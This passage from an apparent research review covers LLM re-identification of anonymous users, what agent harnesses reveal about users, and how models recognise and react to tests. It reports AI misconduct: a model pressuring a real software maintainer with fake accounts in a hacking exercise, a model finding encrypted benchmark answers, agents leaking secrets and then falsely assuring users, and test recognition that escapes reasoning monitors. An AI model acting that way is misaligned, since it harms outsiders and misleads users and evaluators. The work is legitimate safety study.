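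Matching records to people also requires less expertise than it used to. Ko and colleagues gave GPT-5 plain instructions and a sample of 1,000 Netflix records. Given two imprecise ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time. The original hand-built method found it 56% of the time, and Claude 4.5 did so 53% of the time. The researchers also selected 40 search histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, from a set that AOL released in 2006. From these, a web-searching agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate.

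Anonymous people were also protected when nobody wanted to identify them, but an AI agent may identify them while doing unrelated work. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of small invented tables, one with identities and one without, in which exactly one person appeared in both. The user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 46 of 60 tasks and GPT-5 in 8. Each table had only ten records and no near-duplicates, so agents would probably identify people less often in real data.

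### When most targets have no match

Low costs make it tempting to search for everyone, including many people who have no account in the pool. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how this affects precision:

precision = π·TPR ÷ (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

- π is the share of targets who have a true match in the pool.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those targets for whom the system gives the right match. It is the same as recall.
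- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of those same targets for whom it gives a wrong match.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of targets without a match for whom it gives one anyway.

Suppose an employer uses such a system to search a forum for the accounts of 100,000 job applicants. For illustration, assume a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.45, a false match rate (FMR) of 0.02 and a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.01.

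| Applicants with an account in the pool | Right matches | Wrong matches, applicant has an account | Wrong matches, applicant has none | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 4,500 | 200 | 900 | 80% |
| 1 in 100 | 450 | 20 | 990 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45 | 2 | 999 | 4% |

The system's three rates are the same in every row. Precision falls because the number of applicants with no account to find grows, and the system wrongly assigns an account to 1% of them.

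The wrong matches harm people other than the account's owner. If 1 in 100 applicants uses the forum, the employer would judge 450 people by their own posts and 1,010 by a stranger's. Those 1,010 may never learn why they were turned down, and it is hard to prove that an account isn't yours. When the search starts from an anonymous account instead, a false match can expose an uninvolved person to harassment or a police investigation. The mistake is more convincing because that person probably resembles the real owner, perhaps as a colleague in the same field. In Wen and Li's tests, when a model had retrieved the right name but failed to give it, it named somebody else 82% of the time. They warn that misleading an attacker with false details can shift the harm to another person.

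An attacker can reduce false matches by accepting only the most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues report that their system still had about 9% recall at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 had a match. By the formula, that requires an FPIR of about one in a million, but they tested only about 5,000 targets without a match. The 9% must therefore come from a threshold at which none of those 5,000 received a false match. Zero errors in 5,000 is consistent with a true FPIR of up to about 0.06%, and at that rate precision would be under 2%. The test shows that a strict threshold can keep false matches rare, but it is too small to support the 90% figure when so few targets have a match.

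### Whether the test subjects were easy targets

One reader of Lermen and colleagues' summary on LessWrong objected that the people in these tests weren't trying to stay anonymous. Someone who links to their LinkedIn page has little reason to be vague about an employer or home town, and removing the link afterwards doesn't make their posts less revealing.

The researchers acknowledge that the edited Hacker News profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts and that their measured recall may be too high. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should also apply to real accounts, because a well-calibrated system should not make more of them about an average user. On this view, a name the system gives is likely to be right in any setting. The Reddit tests don't select people who had linked their accounts, but they match two halves of one account, which are probably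 more alike than someone's public and secret accounts.

The reply about wrong guesses is weaker than it seems, because precision depends on TPR as well as on the error rates. If careful users reduced TPR from 0.45 to 0.05 while FMR and FPIR stayed at 0.02 and 0.01, precision would fall from 96% to 71% when everyone has a match, and from 80% to 31% when one in ten does. People who guard their anonymity would be harder to find, but a larger share of the names the system gave would be wrong.

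The models might also have learned the connections in training, since the Hacker News users had published them. Lermen and colleagues argue that memory can't be the whole explanation because longer reasoning improved the results. This is limited evidence, since longer reasoning might also help a model retrieve what it learned in training. Wen and Li tested this more directly by running four models with and without web search. Search improved recall every time.

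### Where matching is difficult

*A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) describes a test that found a low risk of language models re-identifying people in well-anonymised Swiss court decisions. The models succeeded only with cases that the researchers had already solved by hand, and only when given hand-picked news articles about those cases. But the test used models from GPT-4's generation. Newer agents can search for such articles themselves, so the result may no longer hold.

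More recently, *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026) reports on a study that combined up to fifteen programs for detecting identifying details in hospitals' clinical notes. Maier, who co-wrote the study, concludes that with enough detectors, replacing those details has become very safe. Clinical notes may also be easier to protect than interviews about published research, since a patient's test results and treatment are seldom published with their name.

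How easily a model can identify someone also varies with their occupation. Counting only confident answers, the set-ups in Wen and Li's test named professors 51% of the time on average and actors 6%. Their confident answers were right 90% of the time for professors and 48% for actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's university, field and publications together point to one person, whereas an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast. The interviews may have exaggerated the difference, because they were about using AI at work and those with actors included only a quarter of the facts collected about the actors, compared with 44% for journalists.

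## Learning about the user from the session: files, accounts, memory and clocks

The software a model runs in can tell it who the user is. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, adds the account's email address to the model's input when the user is logged in. In an early run of their authorship tests, Desai and colleagues asked Claude Code who had written a text by the account's owner, and the model quoted the owner's email address. They describe a single case and give no rate, but they then ran most of their tests through an API to keep account details out of the input. People who test a model on their own writing in such a tool can mistake the model's use of a leaked email address for recognition of their style.

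### What the software adds to a message

The input usually starts with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The harness then adds material from the user's computer, account and earlier sessions. A chat product may also pass on an approximate location. These are some of the things that coding agents add:

| Added material | Example of a tool that adds it | What it can reveal |
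|---|---|---|
| Account email address | Claude Code | Name, often employer |
| User name and latest five change notes from Git, which tracks changes to code | Claude Code | Name, current project |
| Path of the working folder | Codex | Often the user's name or a client's |
| Names of files in that folder | Gemini CLI | Subject of the work |
| Date and time zone | Codex | Rough location |
| Saved memory files | Claude Code | Job, preferences, earlier work |
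| Tool outputs | Any agent | Whatever is in the files and pages it opens |

A clock can also help identify the user. Someone who writes "I turn 40 on Saturday" reveals their full date of birth to a model that knows today's date. If the time zone is stored as a place name, such as Europe/Zurich, it narrows the possible users from 8.3 billion people to about nine million, which is nearly 10 bits of information.

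In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) counted the sources from which 12 agent harnesses load text into the model's input. They had a language model search each harness's code for candidate sources. To test each candidate, they planted a random string in it, started the agent and checked whether the string appeared in the request to the model. They confirmed 282 of 463 candidates, with totals per harness ranging from 15 in Claude Code to 41 in OpenClaw, a personal agent.

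Not all of these 282 sources reveal something about the user, because the researchers were looking for places where an attacker could insert instructions. They therefore excluded most sources that can't carry arbitrary text. Of the 282, 97 are in configuration files and 79 are tools and other add-ons, many of which describe software rather than a person. Another 68 are memory and instruction files, and 38 contain information about the computer or the session. The count probably leaves out the date and time zone, which reveal something about the user but can't carry an attacker's instructions.

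Li and colleagues say that vendors often don't clearly disclose what their harnesses load or when. They did not test how much users notice, but users can't easily check a source they don't know about. The researchers recommend that vendors publish a list of every source, like the component lists that come with some software.

### The picture inside the model

The tests on Reddit comments showed that models can infer unstated traits when asked to guess. Researchers check whether models also do so in ordinary conversations by examining activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from those numbers.

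Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built probes for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. They used language models to generate 13,900 conversations in which an imaginary user had an assigned age, sex, level of education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations x at its last word. The probe then calculated

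p = σ(θ · x)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights θ so that p is close to 1 for one group, such as older adults, and close to 0 for everyone else. On conversations kept out of the training set, the best probes were 98% accurate for age, 97% for status, 96% for education and 94% for sex.

These scores may only show that the conversations revealed the traits, since the instructions for generating the conversations said to make the trait apparent. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on short sequences from the text, without access to the model's activations. It was 92–98% accurate, and all the scores above were within its margin of error. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal picture of the user.

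Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence from changing the activations. They trained a second set of probes on the end of the user's last message, took the direction v that each probe associates with a group, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was answering:

new activations = x + 8v

They did this in ten of the model's layers, for 30 questions per trait. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers produced with opposite settings and correctly matched them to the settings 93–100% of the time. In one case, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but with the user's status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

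So adding these directions can change the answers, and in that case the changed answers misled a supposedly poorer user. But it may also introduce a trait that the model would not have inferred from the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how often users get worse answers because of traits the model inferred by itself.

Later studies have detected user traits in other ways. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes detected wording associated with one sex with over 96% accuracy, but detected the sex suggested by the name at the end of a message with only 72%, so phrasing may affect the activations more than a name does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces a model's internal steps from a liking for heavy weights to the word "Male" as it fills in a biographical form, a set-up the paper describes as relatively contrived.

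Newer methods give more than a yes-or-no answer about a trait chosen in advance. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to extract a model's beliefs about its user from its activations, which worked better than asking the model directly. Anthropic's method, described in Transformer Circuits Thread, trains one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild them from the description. The descriptions sometimes mention traits such as the user's gender, although the training only rewards accurate rebuilding.

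### Whether recognised users get different answers

To test whether a user's identity affects a model's answers in ordinary use, researchers must change the identity and keep the task the same. Zhong and colleagues, in a study published by the research lab Transluce, did this with 280 identities in Claude Code. Each had an email address, a working folder named after the user, and a memory file with a name and an employer or job. The identities formed four groups of 70:

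- well-known people in AI, with a focus on safety researchers
- invented people at the same organisations
- celebrities from outside AI
- invented members of the general public

When told a user's name and background, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could recall specific achievements for 61–71% of the famous users. The main tests used four tasks that had nothing to do with who was asking. Sonnet 5 did three of them. It chose an action in an ethical dilemma and stated how confident it was that it would really act that way, estimated its chance of solving a hard exam question, and responded to requests that might be harmful. Sonnet 4.6 did the fourth, grading an assistant's answer out of 10. Each task used about 100 items, which were the same for every identity.

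The average differences were small. With well-known AI people, the model was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said than with the general public, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the exam questions. Its grades were 0.11 points lower. It refused their borderline requests about as often, but was 10 points more likely to reason before responding to them. Invented people at the same organisations caused smaller shifts in the same direction, and celebrities outside AI barely affected the model's confidence in its own actions.

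Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own actions fell by 5.0 points. The averages for members of the public typically varied by only about 0.6 points, so this drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Askell, and 14 points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. Averages for the public varied by about 3 points on this measure, so the result for Askell is less certain than Bender's. The researchers stress that these results are not evidence about the people named and that they found no sign that anyone had sought special treatment.

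The effect also appears in models other than Claude. The team gave 24 models from six families a plain system prompt that named the user, and compared Askell with ordinary users. In 22 of the 24, the models' confidence in their own actions was lower for Askell. The difference was statistically clear in 16, and no model showed a clear shift the other way. But the person with the largest effect varies between models. In a separate run with all 280 identities, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 reacted most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Askell ranked 45th. An invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, ranked second, so a name doesn't have to be well known to have a large effect.

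A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would miss most of this. In the main tests, models explicitly mentioned who the user was in only 0.84% of trials, although the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning. Older models mentioned it more often, Claude Opus 4.5 in 30% of trials and GLM-4.6 in 64%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash still did in 63%. Most of the effect also remained when reasoning was switched off. Sonnet 5's confidence then dropped by an average of 1.1 points for well-known AI people, compared with 1.3 with reasoning on.

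The study can't show how common such effects are, because the team ran a pilot and scaled up only the tasks where identity seemed to matter. The tasks it dropped mostly had more objective answers. Lower confidence may be more accurate, so it isn't necessarily worse treatment. The tests also mostly measure what models say in response to fixed prompts, rather than how well they do real work for different people.

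Few users are famous AI researchers, so treatment based on inferred age, sex or income would affect far more people. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work in which chatbots performed differently for different kinds of user, but their own tests did not vary those traits.

### Why a model may deny what it knows

Suppose a coding agent has a user's email address in its input but says no when the user asks whether it knows who they are. The denial could be a mistaken self-report, a trained refusal or concealment. A tester can try to find out which if they planted the address and have checked that it affects the agent's answers.

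In a mistaken self-report, the model is wrong about what information it is using, just as its stated reasons for attributing a text may not be the real ones. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out that conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from a made-up account. Its experiments insert a known concept into a model's activations and check whether the model reports it, which models sometimes do. If a denial is an honest mistake, it shouldn't depend much on who asks or what is at stake, and the model should also make the opposite mistake of claiming to use facts that don't affect its answers.

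A trained refusal is likely to depend on the form of the request. A model that has learned not to identify people may say it can't tell who someone is when a user asks directly, but give the name in a guessing game. It may also behave differently in another harness. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used Claude Code, but for only 14 when they used the API. The model could evidently answer most of the questions it left unanswered in Claude Code, although the harness's instructions may also have contributed to the refusals.

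Concealment means that the model uses the fact and denies doing so in order to mislead. Its denials should then change with what it could gain from them, or with whether anyone seems to be watching, and its reasoning or activations might contain a plan to hide the fact. The Transluce results are not evidence of concealment, because the researchers did not ask the models whether the user's identity had affected their answers, and failing to mention something is not the same as denying it.

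### What an agent's choices reveal to others

An agent can also reveal what it knows about the user without stating it. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that browse websites on a user's behalf. In one example, the user asks the agent to look up their role in a trade union's list of members and then register them for a community event. The event's website lets people register through one of several organisations, including the union, or without one. If the agent registers through the union, the website's operator can see that choice in the site's log and infer that the user is a member. Agents that had read the user's affiliation chose the matching organisation in 90% of sessions.

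The researchers tested six models on the full benchmark, which has 100 tasks and 20 kinds of secret. The user always told the agent, "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details", and the second website always had a general option that completed the task. Agents that had visited the first website still chose the option matching the secret in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. They chose the general option in 31.2%, compared with 87.2% for agents that went straight to the second website and so had no secret to reveal.

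The choice is strong evidence for whoever runs the second website. Agents picked a given option only 1.2% of the time when they had read a different secret. Suppose there are four possible secrets, all equally likely beforehand, and the agent has read one of them. If it then clicks on the option for one secret, the probability that this is the right one is

0.611 ÷ (0.611 + 3 × 0.012) = 94%

The leak rate was 73–96 percentage points for facts such as the user's occupation or subscription tier, but under 3 points for their bank or health provider. These figures subtract how often agents chose the same option without knowing the secret. Agents were more likely to leak a fact if they had needed it for the first task, because they were then more likely to write it in their notes. In 18% of sessions, the agent also wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, but it still leaked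 the secret in 57% of those sessions.

In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message assured the user that it had disclosed nothing. In one, Claude said it had "only used that information internally to pick the correct guide to open". The agent openly described what it had done, so it seems more likely that it didn't realise a click can disclose information than that it was trying to hide the leak.

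The websites were simple and invented, and the agents kept their full history between tasks, so leak rates on real sites may differ. The instruction also forbids telling websites things but doesn't mention clicks. Some users might prefer the specific option because it is more relevant to them.

Someone who deals with an agent repeatedly can learn more about its user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that remember their users and deal with other people for them. Its attack, UMPeek, sends the assistant ordinary requests and never asks what it remembers. If a request for restaurant suggestions doesn't mention diet and the assistant recommends vegetarian places, UMPeek hypothesizes that the user is vegetarian. It repeats the request to check whether the choice was a fluke, then tries a different task,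 such as ordering catering. It accepts the hypothesis only if later choices support it and none contradicts it.

The researchers tested UMPeek on memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using invented user histories and at most three requests per target. About half of its claims about users were right, and it recovered half of the facts it was looking for. On a measure that combines precision and recall, UMPeek scored 0.50 and the best of seven other attacks scored 0.18. These figures cover only facts that the researchers confirmed were in the service's memory, so an outsider who didn't know what the service had kept would probably recover a smaller share of the user's history.

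Choosing follow-up requests well matters more than sending many of them. In a larger test on the researchers' own set-up, UMPeek scored 0.65 with about 15 follow-ups selected in response to earlier answers, but 0.28 with about as many in a fixed order. The text of the assistant's first response alone gave a score of almost zero. A single reply may therefore look harmless even when a series of replies exposes what the assistant remembers.

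## Telling a test from real use

People who test AI models also withhold facts, most often that the task is a test. Researchers call a model's ability to work this out "evaluation awareness."

Evaluators avoid telling a model that it is being tested because they want to learn how it behaves when it isn't. Alignment tests, which check whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance, are a much harder problem than tests of what it can do, according to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

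Either kind of test can make a model look better or worse than it is if the model recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also underperform on purpose, or use what it knows about the test to cheat. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

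### What gives a test away

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues sorted the reasons models give for suspecting a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, use four of these categories:

| Category | What the model notices |
|---|---|
| Task formatting | Multiple-choice options, or stiff and impersonal questions |
| Synthetic inputs | Invented names, mock websites, oversimplified code |
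| Memorisation | A question or format from a benchmark it saw in training |
| Meta-reasoning | A situation that someone seems to have arranged to test a particular ability |

Suppose an agent has to sort a company mailbox that holds twelve relevant emails and no newsletters. The chief executive is called Alex Smith. One email reveals a fraud that will kill thousands of people, and the next contains the password needed to cover it up. No single cue proves that this is a test, but together they are stronger evidence. If the odds of a test were 1 to 10 beforehand, and the tidy files, the bland name and the implausible stakes were each five times as common in tests as in real use, the odds would rise to 12.5 to 1, or a probability of about 93%. This assumes the cues are independent, which they probably aren't, since a test writer in a hurry produces all three.

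The timing of a danger can also make models suspect a test. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested models as robot controllers in scenes with a hidden danger, such as an instruction to mix two stock bottles that turn out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. In early versions of the scenes, models often suspected a test when the danger came immediately. Alt therefore put one or two harmless jobs from the same shift before each dangerous one.

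The cues a model uses to tell a test from real use seem to depend on its size. Singh and Chaudhary asked six open models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and synthetic inputs made up over 90% of the reasons given. At around 12 billion parameters, their share fell to about 60%, while memorisation and meta-reasoning rose to about 35%. The researchers also measured how much each word or word fragment in a prompt contributed to the classification. The top 5% accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller of two Phi-3 models and about 45% in the larger one, so the larger model relied more on the prompt as a whole.

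The "larger" models in that comparison are small by current standards, and format still matters above 12 billion parameters. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, examined the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The reasoning included a remark that the prompt looked like a test question on 43% of items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, but on only 0.5% of items from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Comments on the purpose of the request were more common on HarmBench, appearing in 14% of cases. So the same model can use format in one test and apparent intent in another.

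### Measuring the ability

Three questions about evaluation awareness are easy to confuse: whether a model can recognise a test when asked, whether it thinks of the possibility without being asked, and whether it then behaves differently. Most benchmarks address only the first.

The usual method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the highest AUROC among the nine frontier models tested was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

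EvalDetectBench, released in September 2026, updates the method. It has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The model answers up to five questions about each transcript, for instance whether someone needs the output for a real task or wants to assess the model. Its score for the transcript is the share of answers that point to a test:

P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) ÷ K

Here K is the number of questions, and each v is 1 if the answer is "evaluation" and 0 if it is "deployment". Li and colleagues choose the questions separately for each model from a list of 20, because a question that works well on one model can be almost useless on another.

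Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.83, because the transcripts and questions differ.

Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself make the model more suspicious, an effect called priming. AUROC is partly protected from priming because it depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if the question raises every score equally. It can still change if the question makes ambiguous real conversations score higher than obvious tests.

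Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has tested. The real conversations in their study also come from public collections, which probably differ from the traffic any one company sees.

Researchers can use probes to look for this distinction in a model's activations instead of asking the model about it. Heidari and colleagues built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then tested whether the difference in activations also separated real user prompts from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. In all six open models they studied, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe separated the two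 with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Choosing the best of dozens of layers inflates this result, and the probe did worse than chance in some layers. However, a control with random directions suggested that the signal was specific to evaluation.

In the Olmo models, whose intermediate training stages are public, the distinction between tests and real use was present before any chat-assistant training. It became clearer after the first round of that training and then stayed about the same. Models may therefore learn much of the idea of a test from ordinary text.

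### Recognition that goes unmentioned

The simplest way to study whether a model suspects a test without being prompted is to have another model, the judge, read its reasoning and count the suspicions. The counts are often low. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers to MASK questions from each of their six models, and the judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The probe's results also differed from the judge's on which prompts the models had recognised as tests. The correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction correlated more strongly with the judge's results than the probe did.

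In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) also found low rates of test suspicion while studying whether models admit that they tailor answers to a user's views. The rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of the 15 open models. The highest rates were 14.1% for Kimi K2.6 and 12.6% for Inkling.

Models that rarely mention being tested may still recognise tests. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AISI results in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised far more tests when asked afterwards than it had mentioned.

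| Model | Mentioned a test unprompted | Recognised it when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 had a lower unprompted rate than its predecessor, but that alone does not show that it was less aware. Its unprompted and prompted rates may differ because it recognised the tests and said nothing, or because it thought about them only when asked.

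A model that knows it is in a test may not consider what the test is for unless asked. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated hacking challenges that were really tests of Claude Mythos 5's alignment. The model considered that purpose unprompted in 2% of runs, but identified it in 45% of its answers when asked.

To study silent recognition, Donnelly and colleagues built a model that recognises tests but rarely mentions them. They started with Qwen3.5-27B and generated about 164,000 documents describing a fictional company whose models add the section sign, §, to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Training on these documents taught Qwen to do the same. The researchers then took samples of its reasoning, used another model to delete remarks about tests or the sign, and trained their own model to prefer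 the edited versions.

The finished model put the sign in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but mentioned test questions in its reasoning in only 17% of cases. On TruthfulQA the figures were 99.9% and 20%. A monitor that counted only these mentions would have missed about four in five of the answers in which the model signalled a test, so counts of verbalised awareness are a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test.

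The sign seems to track the idea of a test, not just the format. When the system prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in less than 1% of answers on every benchmark for which the researchers report this figure. When the prompt stated that it was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench rose from 5% to 94%. But the model seldom used the sign in agent tasks, even when told they were tests, so the method works mainly for benchmark-style questions.

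Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They compared ten linear probes with two newer kinds of tool, one that translates activations into words and one that answers questions about them. The best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four benchmarks, and on one of the four none was clearly better than guessing. The tools were built on the original model, without any information about the sign. The experiment shows that silent recognition is possible and hard to detect, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary models do it, because this model was trained to stay silent.

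### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Several studies that Donnelly and colleagues review suggest that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem found that strengthening or weakening models' internal signal for a test changed their safety-related behaviour, although the size and direction of the change varied between models. Bronson Schoen and colleagues added thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning or removed them, which changed how often it acted covertly. Santiago Aranguri and Joseph Bloom found that models that mention a test often behave more safely. Katharina Deckenbach and colleagues found that training a model on information about how evaluations work may make it safer even if it never mentions being tested.

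There is also evidence of small effects. Amelie Knecht and colleagues inserted and removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models, and the models' answers changed little if at all. Gema and colleagues found that excluding suspicious responses hardly affected their main result, but those responses made up less than 3% of the total, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

Alt's robot tests show how hard it is to determine whether suspecting a test changes a model's behavior. Where the models' reasoning was visible, it showed suspicion of a test in 19% of the dangerous episodes that called for a single answer and 6% of those in which the model controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of the suspicion, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The two other open models also acted unsafely less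 often when they suspected a test. Yet Alt concludes that awareness had no systematic effect on outcomes.

Part of DeepSeek's gap may come from the setting. Suspicion was more common in chat, where the model only had to answer a question, and DeepSeek was also far safer there. It took unsafe actions in 2% of chat episodes, compared with 80% of simulator episodes. Comparing suspicious and unsuspicious episodes within one setting would be fairer. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to caution. In the episode with bleach and acid, DeepSeek noted that it was probably in an evaluation, guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", and went ahead with the pour.

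A model's reaction to a test therefore depends on whether it recognises the test, what it thinks the evaluator wants, and whether it thinks anyone could be hurt.

### Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answers

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised which test it was taking. The test was BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. On two of the questions, the model came to suspect that the question belonged to a benchmark, identified BrowseComp, and obtained the answers. The benchmark's makers had encrypted the answers, but The Decoder reports that the key was in public code.

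A closer check flagged 11 solutions that the model had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right. The company's correction lowered the model's best result only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

This case combines several ways that models recover withheld facts. The style of the question suggested a test, the model knew about benchmarks from training, and search tools let it find the files. Encryption prevented accidental leaks by keeping the answers from appearing in plain text in search results or training data, but it could not stop an agent that looked for the key.

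### The replay of the July incident

Recognising a test can also lead a model to assume too much about what the test includes. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The evaluators had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

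Nobody had hidden from the model that this was an exercise, but the model mistook the maintainer for a simulated character in it.

Järviniemi and colleagues, of UK AISI, replayed the incident to see whether better information would have stopped the attack. Models on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took such a summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

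With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked.

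Mythos 5's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. It often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. By Bayes' rule, a cue that is equally likely in either case should not change the odds. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task.

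A count of how often models say they suspect a test can miss cases where a model recognizes the test without saying so. It can also include false alarms, because a model may say that everything is simulated as an excuse rather than because it has worked that out.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Opus 5.5. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, and the researchers say they can't confidently separate better alignment from better recognition of tests.

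Results from GPT-6 Astra are hard to interpret for a different reason. It attempted an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that its tools' responses were fabricated, so it might have behaved differently with real targets. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said that a real person was part of a simulation.

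### Possible remedies

Evaluators can make tests more realistic the way Alt did, with harmless lead-in jobs and instructions worded as a busy colleague would word them. But a capable model can check details, so evaluators have to get all of them right. In the simulated hacking challenges, Mythos 5 examined security certificates to decide whether it had reached the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Using real systems would solve this, but real internet access allowed the July test to reach outsiders. A test can still be useful if it doesn't convince the model every time. Evaluators can measure how much suspicion each version arouses and fix the worst ones. Alt's camera images weren't photorealistic, yet the models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated.

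Replaying real conversations removes the need to invent a user. In the method Marcus Williams and colleagues proposed on OpenAI's alignment blog in 2025, an evaluator deletes the last reply from a real conversation and has the new model write it instead. Li and colleagues found that this method has a weakness because the earlier replies still carry the style of the model that wrote them. Conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 looked most like real use to every model they tested. Which model wrote the conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and regenerating up to nine messages barely reduced this. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family of models, and offer a statistical correction when none are available. For agents, the evaluator also has to simulate what the tools return, so realism becomes a problem again.

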